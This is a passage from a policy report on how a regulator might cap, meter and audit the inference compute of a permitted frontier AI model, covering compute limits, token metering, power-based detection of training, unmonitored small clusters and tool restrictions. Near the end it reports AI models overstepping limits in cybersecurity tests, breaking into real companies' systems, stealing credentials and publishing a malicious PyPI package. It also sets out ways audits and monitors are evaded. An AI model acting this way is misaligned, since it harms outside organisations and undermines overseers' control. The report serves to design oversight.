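The two versions differ in where the counting stops. Under the LessWrong proposal, counting stopped at an input only if it consisted of random numbers or of material that provably existed before the cut-off date. Aguirre's exception for significant human changes is much easier to exploit. A user could have a person rewrite the agent's notes every evening and claim a new count each morning. Aguirre also excludes from the count trained models that people have tried and discarded "on the basis of human judgment". If a drafter applied that exception to answers, a user could make 1,000 attempts, have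 a person pick the best and count only that one. A permit condition should include neither of Aguirre's exceptions.

#### One output or the whole cluster?

The Inference Compute Rate has an ambiguity that matters a great deal to large hosts. The definition covers only computation that contributes to the next output in a series, so each customer's conversation, which doesn't depend on the others, would have its own small rate. But Aguirre approximates the rate for a model running steadily as the total speed of the cluster. Under that reading, a company serving one popular model from 200,000 H100s at peak speed would break the law even if no single customer used more than one chip's worth.

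The chapter describes a system of connected neural networks and other software, which favours the narrower reading. A drafter should state that compute is added together across copies that exchange messages or share notes, but not across independent conversations.

#### Other FLOP/s limits

Koopmanschap and Barten list a strict limit of 10^20 FLOP/s and a regulated level of 10^18 for Aguirre, and 10^19 and 10^17 for a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, and colleagues. Aguirre's ceiling can look lenient by comparison, but their table classes all four figures as limits on processing speed and does not distinguish limits on facilities from limits on models.

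ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require a data centre or cloud provider to hold a compute licence at 10^17 FLOP/s, the lower of Miotti's figures. That is about 100 H100s, whatever they are running, and the licence obliges the operator to track its hardware and know its customers. The threshold does not limit how much compute one model may use for inference. Miotti's earlier work does not limit inference either. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a cap of 10^24 FLOP on training. The paper's draft treaty prohibits both developing and using systems above a threshold, but that threshold is based on development compute, so a model below it could run for any length of time.

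ControlAI's application licence is more useful for drafting an inference condition. Developers would need it to build on a licensed model, and approval would be automatic unless their changes significantly upgraded the model's capabilities. A regulator could treat a large increase in the inference budget as such an upgrade.

### A worked cap for one permit

Suppose the permitted model has 100 billion active parameters and the regulator has tested it with up to ten runs on each problem, each using up to 250 million tokens. The most compute tested on one problem is therefore 2.5 billion tokens, or 5 × 10^20 FLOP. The model stayed below the level of danger the regulator was worried about, but its scores were still rising, so the regulator sets the cap at that amount.

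| Amount of inference | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the earlier example | 10 million | 2 × 10^18 |
| Longest single run tested | 250 million | 5 × 10^19 |
| Proposed cap per task | 2.5 billion | 5 × 10^20 |
| 1,000 attempts in the earlier example | 10 billion | 2 × 10^21 |
| One hour at Aguirre's ceiling | 1.8 trillion | 3.6 × 10^23 |

The cap per task is not enough on its own. A holder could spend all 2.5 billion tokens on one continuous run, ten times longer than any the regulator has seen, so the condition needs a limit on single runs too. It might read:

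> The holder shall not allow more than 5 × 10^20 operations on one task in any 30 days, or more than 5 × 10^19 operations in one run. A task is all work towards the same result for the same person, or for people acting together. It includes failed attempts, checking, work by other models and tools on AI chips, and earlier work whose outputs or notes the system reuses, whether or not a person has edited them. A run that continues from the notes of an earlier run is part of that run.

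To count operations, the permit would need a schedule of weights for different number formats, and it should exclude the model's original training. Some cases would still be hard to decide. For example, if a company asks for 40 unrelated repairs to one program, it is unclear whether they count as one result or 40. Guidance with examples would help more than a longer definition. The regulator could also require holders to notify it when they reach, say, a fifth of the cap, so that they raise doubtful cases early.

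A task that reached the cap would cost about $3,000 at the highest price AISI paid in its hacking tests, so price alone would not keep tasks under the cap.

### The case for leaving inference free

Some of the strictest proposals for AI development do not cap inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for training above 10^22 FLOP and restrict AI research, but it would let people keep using current models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) builds on the same plan and allows inference on existing systems because they "are not catastrophically dangerous".

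There are good practical reasons to let inference continue. By Barnett's figures, a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, so policing inference means monitoring far smaller clusters. Continued use also makes restraint cheaper and easier to accept politically. If inference becomes dangerous only in enormous quantities, dangerous amounts may be feasible only on large clusters, which the authorities would already be monitoring.

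That last argument depends on the numbers. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. If the model fits in their memory, those chips could finish the 1,000-attempt job in about two weeks, even at a tenth of peak speed. The evidence on hacking tasks suggests that a determined user would gain a good deal from much smaller jobs.

#### Does the premise hold in late 2026?

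Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is broad. It covers models that could directly cause catastrophic harm, models that could substantially help to develop such models, and models that someone could modify to do either.

On direct harm, AISI's hacking results are worrying but inconclusive, because breaking into a test network is far from causing a catastrophe. The part about helping to develop dangerous models is harder to satisfy. METR's agents made modest progress on its AI research task, and stronger models have come out since. Barnett describes AI companies as racing to automate their own research. Whether that amounts to "substantial" help is a matter of judgement, and Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself.

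The premise is therefore reasonable for a grandfathered model from 2024, but it is no longer safe to assume for every model in use in December 2026. Scher and colleagues say that governments would have to control inference as well as training once a model could cause catastrophe through inference or substantially automate AI development. They advise stopping before anyone trains such a model, which is of little use to a regulator deciding on a permit for one that already exists.

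A cap is mainly useful for a strong model that looks acceptable at the tested budgets but may not be at larger ones. If a model can help someone build a weapon in 10,000 tokens, a cap of 2.5 billion won't prevent that, and the regulator should refuse the permit or restrict who may use the model. The controls Barnett has in mind for a dangerous model are detecting forbidden work and restricting chips to approved models, neither of which limits the amount of compute. If the model's scores on dangerous tasks have flattened well below the level of concern, a cap mostly adds paperwork.

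### What a cap costs, and how quickly it goes out of date

The main drawback of the cap in the worked example is that it restricts long projects. By AISI's estimates of token use, a cap of 2.5 billion tokens stops the model from doing much more than a week's worth of human work on one problem in any 30 days, whether the problem is a network intrusion or a new drug. The loss would be large in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

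A per-task cap makes access slightly fairer. Ord notes that inference scaling ends the period in which a modest subscription bought everyone the same quality of answer, and a cap limits how much better an answer rich users can buy. But this is a weak reason to slow down medical research. It would be better to let the permit holder apply for a higher cap for a named project, supported by tests at the higher budget. The regulator would need to decide quickly, since a three-month wait for permission to do two weeks of computing would discourage most applicants.

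Any fixed limit also becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, while Barnett gives a range from 3 to 60. If the same rates applied to inference, which is uncertain, holding capability steady would require lowering a general ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s to about 4 × 10^18 after three years at the slow rate, or to less than 2 × 10^18 after one year at the fast rate. Cheaper and faster chips would also bring more small operators above the ceiling. Aguirre acknowledges both problems and expects compute caps to become harder to maintain.

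A cap on one grandfathered model should drift more slowly, though better scaffolding and checkers still let its holder do more within the cap. The draft treaty cites a change of this kind, new prompting techniques, as an example of progress that lowers the compute a dangerous system needs.

Proposals handle the drift in different ways. Parties to the draft treaty would review its main threshold at least once a year. The LessWrong proposal would have raised its thresholds slightly every day to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities at the end of a pause. It would also have let a board of experts lower them rapidly after a discovery. The EU AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote on this point, lets the Commission amend the training threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

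For a single permit, the regulator can set the cap at the largest compute budget it found acceptable in its latest round of tests, and state the date of the next round in the permit. If that round is late, the old cap should continue to apply. Letting the cap lapse would give the holder a reason to delay the tests, and cutting it to zero would deny customers the model because of the regulator's backlog. The regulator should be able to lower the cap at short notice when someone publishes a method that gets much more capability from the same compute, but should raise it only after testing the model at the higher budget.

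## Metering inference and checking compliance

A cap of 2.5 billion tokens per task is hard to enforce unless someone counts the tokens. The permit holder is best placed to count them but also has the most to gain from a low count. The regulator therefore needs the holder's records and a way to check them against evidence the holder doesn't control.

### From one request to a monthly report

Suppose an agent running on the permitted model, which has 100 billion active parameters, sends a 20,000-token request in the middle of a long task. The host has stored results for 18,000 of those tokens from earlier steps, so it only has to process the other 2,000. The model then writes 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 200-token command. In total the host computes 2,000 + 3,000 + 200 = 5,200 tokens, which takes about 10^15 FLOP. A regulator who counted only the visible output would record 200 tokens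 and underestimate the work by a factor of 26.

Hosts already record most of what this calculation needs. Ansari examined what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's AWS Bedrock offered in May 2026. All four report the tokens used in each request, since they bill for them, and all four account in some form for reasoning tokens and stored text. A permit could require a monthly file of these records, grouped by account and task, without asking the host to build a new meter, though verifying the records would be harder than obtaining them.

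| Evidence | What it shows | Who could falsify it or get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts | Text read and written in each request | The host, which runs the meter |
| Reasoning-token counts | Work the user never sees | The host, since the user has nothing to compare the count with |
| Account identity | Who ordered the work | Users with several accounts or false documents |
| Rate limits | The most one account could have used | The host, by raising a limit; users, by opening more accounts |
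| Cloud records | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | The cloud company; a customer who also uses chips elsewhere |
| Electrical measurements | Whether chips are training a model or doing the declared work | An operator who interferes with the measurements used for comparison |
| Re-run samples | Whether logged work came from the declared model | An operator who leaves work out of the log |

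Counts of reasoning tokens are the least reliable, because providers usually hide the reasoning from paying customers. *CoIn* (2025) proposes that the provider make a tamper-evident record from fingerprints of the hidden tokens for a trusted auditor to check. In tests, this caught inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. But *Token Inflation* (2026) found that a dishonest provider could still get past this audit and two others.

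These studies deal with providers who overcharge. A permit holder close to its cap would instead want the count to be too low, and an audit that confirms the reported tokens are genuine may not reveal tokens the holder never reported. Signing the records doesn't solve this either. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) warns that cryptographic checks give little assurance when the provider controls the whole process, since it can sign a false count as easily as a true one. Invoices are a better check, because a host that under-reports to the regulator must either bill customers for more tokens than it declared or provide the extra computing for free.

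#### Accounts, logs and rate limits

An account identifies the payer, who may not be the person using the model. A company that builds a product on the model may send requests from thousands of customers through one account. The per-task cap requires the host to link work done for the same person, so the permit should make such companies pass on an identifier for each customer. Ansari describes the vendors' current checks as account authentication and request tracing, which fall short of full regulatory identity checks.

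The host also has to keep its logs long enough to check compliance with the cap. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can arrange for it to keep none of their content. Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. If the cap covers any 30-day period, a host that keeps logs for 30 days would delete the record of a task's start just as the task reached its limit. The permit can require the host to keep token counts and account identifiers for a year without keeping any text.

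Rate limits restrict how fast an account can use a model. Anthropic's Tier 1 accounts could send 30,000 input tokens a minute, and Tier 4 accounts up to 10 million. At full speed, a Tier 1 account would send 1.3 billion input tokens in 30 days, about half the cap in the worked example. A Tier 4 account could send 2.5 billion in a little over four hours. A rate limit is therefore a poor substitute for a per-task cap, but the regulator can use it to decide which accounts to watch. The regulator can largely ignore small accounts unless several of them appear to be working together.

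### Cloud providers as checkers

Cloud companies could supply records that don't come from the permit holder. Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government should make compute providers verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI. Later work by Heim and others proposes that cloud companies also keep records, verify customers' claims and help enforce the rules. Ansari thinks the idea also applies to inference but warns that the practical details don't. A training run is a long job for an identifiable customer, whereas inference consists of a great many small requests, many generated by software.

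How much a cloud company can see depends on what it sells. If customers reach a model through the cloud company's own service, as with Bedrock and Vertex AI, every request passes through its systems, so it can keep its own count. Google logs prompts and responses for certain Claude models for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's own retention practice. A regulator could compare Google's count with Anthropic's. When a cloud company serves its own model, as Google does with Gemini, the regulator can't make this comparison and would need an outside auditor.

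A company that only rents out chips knows how many a customer has and for how long, but it usually can't count tokens. Chip-hours still set an upper bound on the customer's computation. A thousand H100s running at peak speed for 30 days can perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. One task at the proposed cap takes 5 × 10^20 FLOP, about one five-thousandth of that. Chip-hours could therefore expose a permit holder who hides half its business, but normal variation in how busy the chips are would hide a single task that runs to twice its cap.

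According to Ansari, cloud records also don't prove where the chip that processed a request was, because they show the region that accepted or routed the request. This matters if a permit allows inference in only one country.

### How much hosts could do now

Ansari's September 2026 study is the broadest assessment of these methods. It covers twenty mechanisms: six for monitoring inference, seven for verifying claims about it and seven for enforcing rules. They include the meters and rate limits described above as well as controls on tools. Ansari rated how ready each mechanism was for use, based mainly on the four vendors' documentation and academic research. Ansari then judged how well each would work against twelve kinds of adversary: developers, deployers (the organisations that run a model), users and people who retrain a model, each at low, medium and high capability.

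Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms have a commercial basis already in use. Two more need perhaps two or three years of integration work. One of these is attestation from a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that can prove which software it is running. Two others still need research. One of them is zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a host prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. Producing these proofs for a frontier model currently takes far too much computing. The last mechanism, reporting the energy used by each request, is speculative because none of the vendors offers it.

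"In use" is a fairly easy standard to meet. A billing record qualifies even if no outsider can check it. The ratings against adversaries are much less encouraging. Ansari rates thirteen mechanisms as adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a highly capable one. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, because it can use its own data centres, where it controls the meters, filters and logs. Ansari credits trusted execution environments, signed records of tool calls and rate limits with partial protection against such a state. The rating for rate limits seems generous. Ansari reasons that the state would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a state with enough chips can set its own limits.

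Most of these ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness ratings for seven of the mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two. Nobody else rated the mechanisms against the adversaries, so the finding about states is unchecked. Ansari also searched the vendors' documents for keywords instead of reading them in full, and the AWS evidence comes from a single guide of about 4,800 pages. The exact counts therefore deserve less weight than the general pattern, which follows from who controls the equipment. The more favourable ratings apply to a domestic permit, because the holder is a company with assets and staff within the regulator's reach.

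### Inspectors at the data centre

An international agreement has to work even when a government doesn't trust the operator. Article VII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and an international technical body would choose how to check. It could station inspectors on site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power use, heat and network traffic. It could also re-run declared workloads to see whether the results matched. If these methods gave too little assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off.

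The draft relies on on-site inspectors because current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners bypass remote monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms built into chips that are secure enough to withstand attacks by a capable state. Permanent inspectors have a precedent in the nuclear industry, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial power plant.

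The technical body could also restrict the connections between chips. In large training runs, thousands of chips must repeatedly combine their updates to the model's parameters, which requires fast connections. When a host runs a finished model, separate copies can answer separate requests without exchanging data. With the algorithms of 2025, slow cables between groups of chips would therefore allow inference but make large-scale training impractical. Training methods that need less communication would weaken this control, so the draft restricts research into some of them.

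Slow cables don't enforce an inference cap, because 1,000 parallel attempts at one problem don't need to communicate with each other. Article VII would also let the technical body limit the chips' speed in FLOP/s. The draft includes this power to help distinguish inference from training, but a speed limit would also cap a facility's total inference.

#### Why the purpose of inference is harder to check

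Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. A large training run needs many connected chips and produces distinctive network traffic. Dangerous inference can use the same model, chips and software as harmless inference and differ only in content. They could largely leave this problem aside for 2025 models, but they warn that it becomes harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improve.

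One response is to have software classify every prompt, tool call and output, as AI companies already do to look for forbidden uses. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects that adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the software had checked everything. Users could also disguise their requests. Chips could instead run only approved models, but someone would have to decide which models were safe, and the chips would have to prove which one they were running. Scher notes that digital rights management, the closest precedent, has a poor record.

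An inference cap avoids part of this problem, because a regulator can count tokens without knowing whether they concern vaccines or weapons. But if the cap is per task rather than on total use, the host enforcing it often has to look at the content to see which requests belong to the same task.

### Checking declared work in 2026

Research this year has made re-running inference a much stronger check. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Two runs of the same model on the same prompt may therefore differ slightly, so auditors have had to accept approximate matches. This leaves operators some room to hide changes or extra work.

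*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that these differences mostly have identifiable causes. Repeated runs with the same type of chip, software, number format and division of work between chips matched in every bit, except where a few software routines added numbers in an unpredictable order. The only important condition that changes from moment to moment is the batch size, the number of requests the chip processes together, which a host can record as one extra number per step. Undeclared requests in a batch can alter the rounding, so a re-run may reveal them. Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces the results of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, though mainly for a small model, so the auditor doesn't need identical chips.

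With exact matching, a regulator can check a large log by sampling it. If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false record, by the same formula as for repeated attempts. Re-running 300 replies of 1,000 tokens on the example model takes about 6 × 10^16 FLOP, or one minute on a single H100 at peak speed. Getting access to the model and the prompts is therefore harder than doing the computing.

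Sampling can't directly find a request that the operator never logged, but measurements from outside the chip may help. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to a chip's power supply, recorded the chip doing permitted work, and trained a detector to flag anything different. The detector caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours. The experiment used a single chip and a tiny model. Inspectors would also have to supervise the recordings of permitted work, because if the operator interferes with them, the detector can miss training without any sign that it has failed.

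A meter for a whole facility is easier to install and protect. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses simulated data to test a way to detect training from the regular rise and fall in power as chips alternate between computing and communicating. With two or more readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise tested hid many short periods of training, but the method still detected at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small-scale training, that disguise also at least roughly doubled the compute needed.

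Both electrical methods distinguish training from inference, which would help a regulator enforce a rule that a facility may only run existing models. Neither method counts tokens or identifies a task. The best available way to check an inference cap is to both re-run samples of the log and compare the log's total with the chips' running time, but a single undeclared task would still be hard to find.

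### What sixteen unmonitored chips can do

The 16 H100s that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored can each perform about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s at peak with 16-bit numbers. Suppose they generate text at 10% of that speed. For the model with 100 billion active parameters:

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.1 ≈ 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s

1.6 × 10^15 / (2 × 10^11) ≈ 7,900 tokens a second

7,900 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 680 million tokens a day

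At 50 tokens a second each, that is enough for about 160 copies of an agent to work around the clock. The cluster would reach the proposed cap of 2.5 billion tokens for one task in less than four days, and in 30 days it could produce about eight times that amount. Changing the assumptions doesn't help much:

| Cluster | Tokens a day | Time to reach 2.5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s at 10% of peak, 16-bit numbers | 680 million | 4 days |
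| 16 H100s at 10% of peak, 8-bit numbers | 1.4 billion | 2 days |
| 8 H100s at 10% of peak, 16-bit numbers | 340 million | 7 days |
| 16 H100s at 1% of peak, 16-bit numbers | 68 million | 37 days |

Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip threshold with training in mind, and it suits that purpose because even at half of peak speed with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit on training. Inference needs so much less computing that a cluster too small to train a forbidden model can easily exceed a cap on running one.

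The draft considers lowering the threshold to eight chips, but that would only double the time and would give inspectors far more clusters to find. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would draw only 16 kW, at the rate of about 1 kW per chip used earlier for large facilities. Scher and colleagues expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. Scher describes clusters of around eight as "effectively undetectable" and regards secret data centres as the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI research.

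The regulator has a better chance of controlling who holds the model. If only three companies have copies of its parameters, someone else with 16 chips can't run it. Security against theft therefore matters as much to an inference cap as metering does. Rewards for informants could help too, since someone has to buy the chips, install them and copy the model. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

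### Open-weight models and developers' own use

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, no company sees all of its use. Ansari concludes that a model running on someone's own machine has no shared monitoring system, which leaves only controls on the hardware. The small-cluster calculation shows that those can do little. The draft agreement accepts that governments can't stop people from using models that are already public, and would instead prohibit further training of them above 10^23 FLOP. For a grandfathered open-weight model, a permit can bind the large companies that host it, but its cap will mostly inconvenience customers who use those hosts instead of their own chips. For the cap to work on a closed model, the permit has to forbid publishing the parameters.

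A developer's own use is also hard to meter, because when a company's researchers run its model, there is no customer or invoice, and often no outside host, to provide the independent records described above. The amount of inference can be large, since developers use their models to write code, run experiments and produce training data. Ansari cites work finding that the EU AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but says that no one has developed practical rules for applying the Act's duties to inference.

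A permit can close much of this gap by requiring the developer to treat each internal team as an account and send its requests through the same meter as everyone else's. The developer would then have to explain how it divided all its chip-hours among training, customers and internal work. A large unexplained remainder would justify an inspection. Staff should also have a protected way to report unmetered use to the regulator, since they may be the only people outside management who know about it.

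### Protecting users' privacy

Token counts reveal fairly little about a user, but re-running a request requires its prompt, and grouping requests into tasks may require reading many of them. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance and says it is unresolved whether existing privacy laws, including the EU's GDPR, would allow monitoring detailed enough for effective enforcement. People ask AI models about their health, their legal problems and their employers' secrets, so a government archive of prompts would be dangerous even if it made the cap easier to enforce.

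The regulator doesn't need such an archive. The monthly file can contain token counts, times and coded account numbers, while the text stays with the host. The host can group requests into tasks and report only tasks that exceed a fifth of the cap, the notification point suggested for the worked example. For re-runs, inspectors can bring checking software to the host's premises and take away only a pass or fail result for each sample.

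The main difficulty is with customers whose text the host has agreed not to keep, since nobody can re-run a deleted prompt. The host could re-run a random sample of their requests under the inspectors' software before deleting the text. It could also keep the text for a short period, encrypted so that neither the host nor the regulator can open it alone. Customers who refuse both could still use the model under a much lower cap, so that errors in their token counts would do less harm.

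## Restricting tools and limiting access to vetted users

A meter records how much a model computes, but an agent can do serious harm with very little computing. A command that sends a payment or publishes a malicious program might take 200 tokens, so a task at the proposed cap of 2.5 billion tokens has room for more than 12 million of them. A permit therefore also needs conditions on what the model can reach and who may direct it. In 2026 the US government restricted who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the same months, models run by trusted testers broke into real companies' systems because they could reach the open internet.

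### Four settings for each tool

The drafter of a tool condition lists every tool the holder plans to connect and picks a setting for each. The permit can ban the tool, allow it only in a sandbox, require a person to approve each use, or reserve it for vetted users, whose identity and purpose someone has checked. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment where programs can reach the outside only through connections the operator has opened. A permit can also combine settings, for example by reserving a tool for vetted users and still requiring approval for each use.

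The holder should enforce the settings in the scaffolding, which can check each of the model's requests against the permit's list, then run it, refuse it or hold it for a person to review. Training the model to refuse also helps, but it is a poor substitute for these checks. Ansari found that retraining a model removes the controls built into it, while controls on the surrounding platform can survive. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, cautions organisations that test hacking agents against relying only on prompts or built-in safeguards.

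For a capable model like the one in the earlier examples, the schedule might look like this. The settings are judgements that a regulator would adjust based on its test results.

| Tool | Ordinary users | Vetted users | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | Allow in isolation | Allow in isolation, with connections to named systems | Holder tries to break out before first use and after each change |
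| Open internet access | Allow search and reading through the holder's own service only | Allow within a written scope | Live monitor that can stop the run |
| Biological design software | Ban | Allow in isolation for a named project | Institution vouches for the user; holder logs the designs |
| Remote laboratories | Ban | Require approval of each experiment | Laboratory reviews the order itself |
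| Payments | Require approval of each payment | Same, with a small allowance for routine purchases | Bank or card company enforces the limit |

Isolating a model protects outsiders from what the model does, but not from what users do with its results. Biological design software, which proposes proteins or genetic sequences with chosen properties, can run on a sealed computer, but a user can still copy a design and leave with it. Preventing misuse of such software therefore depends mostly on vetting its users.

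In a remote laboratory, robots follow instructions from software to carry out experiments, which can turn a design into physical material. Requiring approval beforehand works well here because staff can review the whole experiment before it starts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) links to a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices. The company is opening the preview to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers. A permit could eventually require such a standard, but it shouldn't depend on one still in preview.

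Human approval works only for rare actions. The 16 H100s in the earlier example could run 160 copies of an agent, and if each copy used a tool once a minute, reviewers would face 9,600 requests an hour. Even specialist reviewers make mistakes: Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use too long. For payments, the approver should see the payee and amount as recorded in the payment system, because the model's description of the purchase may be wrong.

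### Listing permitted tools or forbidden ones

For a model that needs a permit at all, a list of permitted tools is better than a list of forbidden ones. A list of forbidden tools is easier to agree on and leaves developers free to connect anything new. Its main weakness is that a dangerous new tool is lawful until someone amends the list. With a list of permitted tools, the permit holder has to wait for approval of each addition. This would be tiresome for harmless tools, so the regulator could approve whole classes at once, such as calculators and read-only databases.

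A list of allowed or banned tools doesn't work if it treats a command line as a single tool. A command line is a text interface that can start almost any program on a computer. With an open internet connection, it can fetch web pages, install software, send email and instruct a payment service. Banning browsers therefore has little effect if the permit allows an unrestricted command line.

The permit should define a general tool by what it can reach, including network addresses, files, programs and passwords. Anthropic now asks outside organisations to work roughly this way when they test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. By default, the test environment has no internet access and only one outside connection, to the model's API. The keys for that connection stay outside the environment. *Securing AI testing environments* adds that operators should limit an agent's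 permissions and give it short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke.

Permissions should specify both the address a model can reach and what it can do there. Programmers routinely download packages from PyPI, the public registry of Python software, so a drafter might well allow access to it. But anyone who can open an account there can also publish a package, and one of Anthropic's models published a malicious one during a test. Limiting access to a stored copy of the registry would allow downloads but not uploads.

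Customers connect many tools themselves. A customer's software could present a payment service to the model under a harmless name such as "lookup", and the holder might not notice. Ansari cites an argument by Williams and colleagues that voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer should come before direct regulation of companies that build on its model. A permit can follow that order by binding the holder, who would write the tool list into customer contracts and cut off customers who ignored it. The condition might read:

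> The holder shall connect the model, and let customers connect it, only to the tools and only for the operations listed in the schedule. If a tool can start programs or open network connections, every program and address it can reach counts as part of the tool. The holder shall test these limits before first use and after every change, and shall stop any run that exceeds them.

### Measuring what a tool adds

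Before choosing a setting, the regulator should find out what each tool adds to the model. The inference experiments described earlier don't show this, because they varied the token budget and not the tools. There is also no exchange rate for tools like the one Ord uses for compute. A tool's value depends heavily on the task. For example, a code runner that greatly improves a model's programming may do nothing for its essays.

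A clean test keeps the model, the tasks and the token budget fixed. The tester runs the model with every tool and then removes one at a time:

loss from removing a tool = score with all tools − score with all except that one

This can badly underrate a tool that has a substitute. If the model has a command line, removing its browser may cost nothing, because it can fetch the same pages with a command. The tester should therefore also start with no tools and add them singly:

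gain from adding a tool = score with that tool alone − score with no tools

With five tools, the two procedures need 12 set-ups: one with all the tools, one with none, five with all but one tool and five with only one. Testing every combination would take 2^5, or 32, set-ups. The earlier estimate for hacking tests was about $5,000 per set-up, for five runs on each of 100 tasks. At that rate, 12 set-ups would cost about $60,000 and 32 would cost about $160,000. If the gain from adding a tool differs widely from the loss from removing it, the regulator should test that tool in pairs with the others.

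Some tools are too dangerous to test with real effects. In one set of experiments, Anthropic had another language model simulate every tool, so the model being tested received invented results and affected nothing outside the experiment. A regulator could test payments or laboratory orders the same way. The method shows what a model would try to do, but an invented laboratory result can't show whether the experiment would have worked.

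### When the set-up contradicts the rule

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They had then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour.

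Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were looking for a hidden piece of text in a fictional company's network. They were told in their prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

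In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company, took passwords and other credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued. In another test, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

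Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It found fictional instructions telling employees to install a Python package that didn't exist, and decided to publish a malicious package under that name. This required a PyPI account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. Claude tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider that didn't require one. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, whose credentials Claude stole and used.

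These incidents matter to a drafter because the restriction existed only in writing, and was worded as a false statement about the environment. Anthropic now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the description is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The PyPI case also shows that banning one tool may achieve little, since Claude had no way to pay for a phone number but found a method that didn't need one.

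A short acceptance test would probably have missed these break-ins, which occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a regulator making 500 runs would have a 2% chance of seeing even one, although the true rate must have varied greatly between set-ups. Checking the connections directly is far more reliable than waiting for a model to find an open one.

Anthropic admitted in August that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Its new rules require testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside another sandbox. They should confirm that each task has a solution, since agents that can't reach their target tend to look elsewhere. During the test, a monitor given the permitted scope should end any run that goes outside it.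 For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts requests or actions into allowed and forbidden and can block a tool call before it runs.

Correct configuration would not have been enough in every case. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier that was supposed to be closed. At the UK's AI Security Institute, testers had deliberately given agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests and resumed most work around 1 October, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring.

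How much the models were to blame is still disputed. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it was also blaming the models for motivated reasoning, which let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and for recklessness in pursuing a narrow task. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident and said it had hired METR to investigate independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. A permit could simply require the holder to check the set-up if that alone had been at fault, but a model that explains away evidence of a mistake needs barriers and monitors that don't depend on its judgement.

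### Programmes for vetted users

Irregular and the AI Security Institute were the kind of organisations that vetting is meant to let in. Vetting addresses a different danger, which is a user who wants to do harm.

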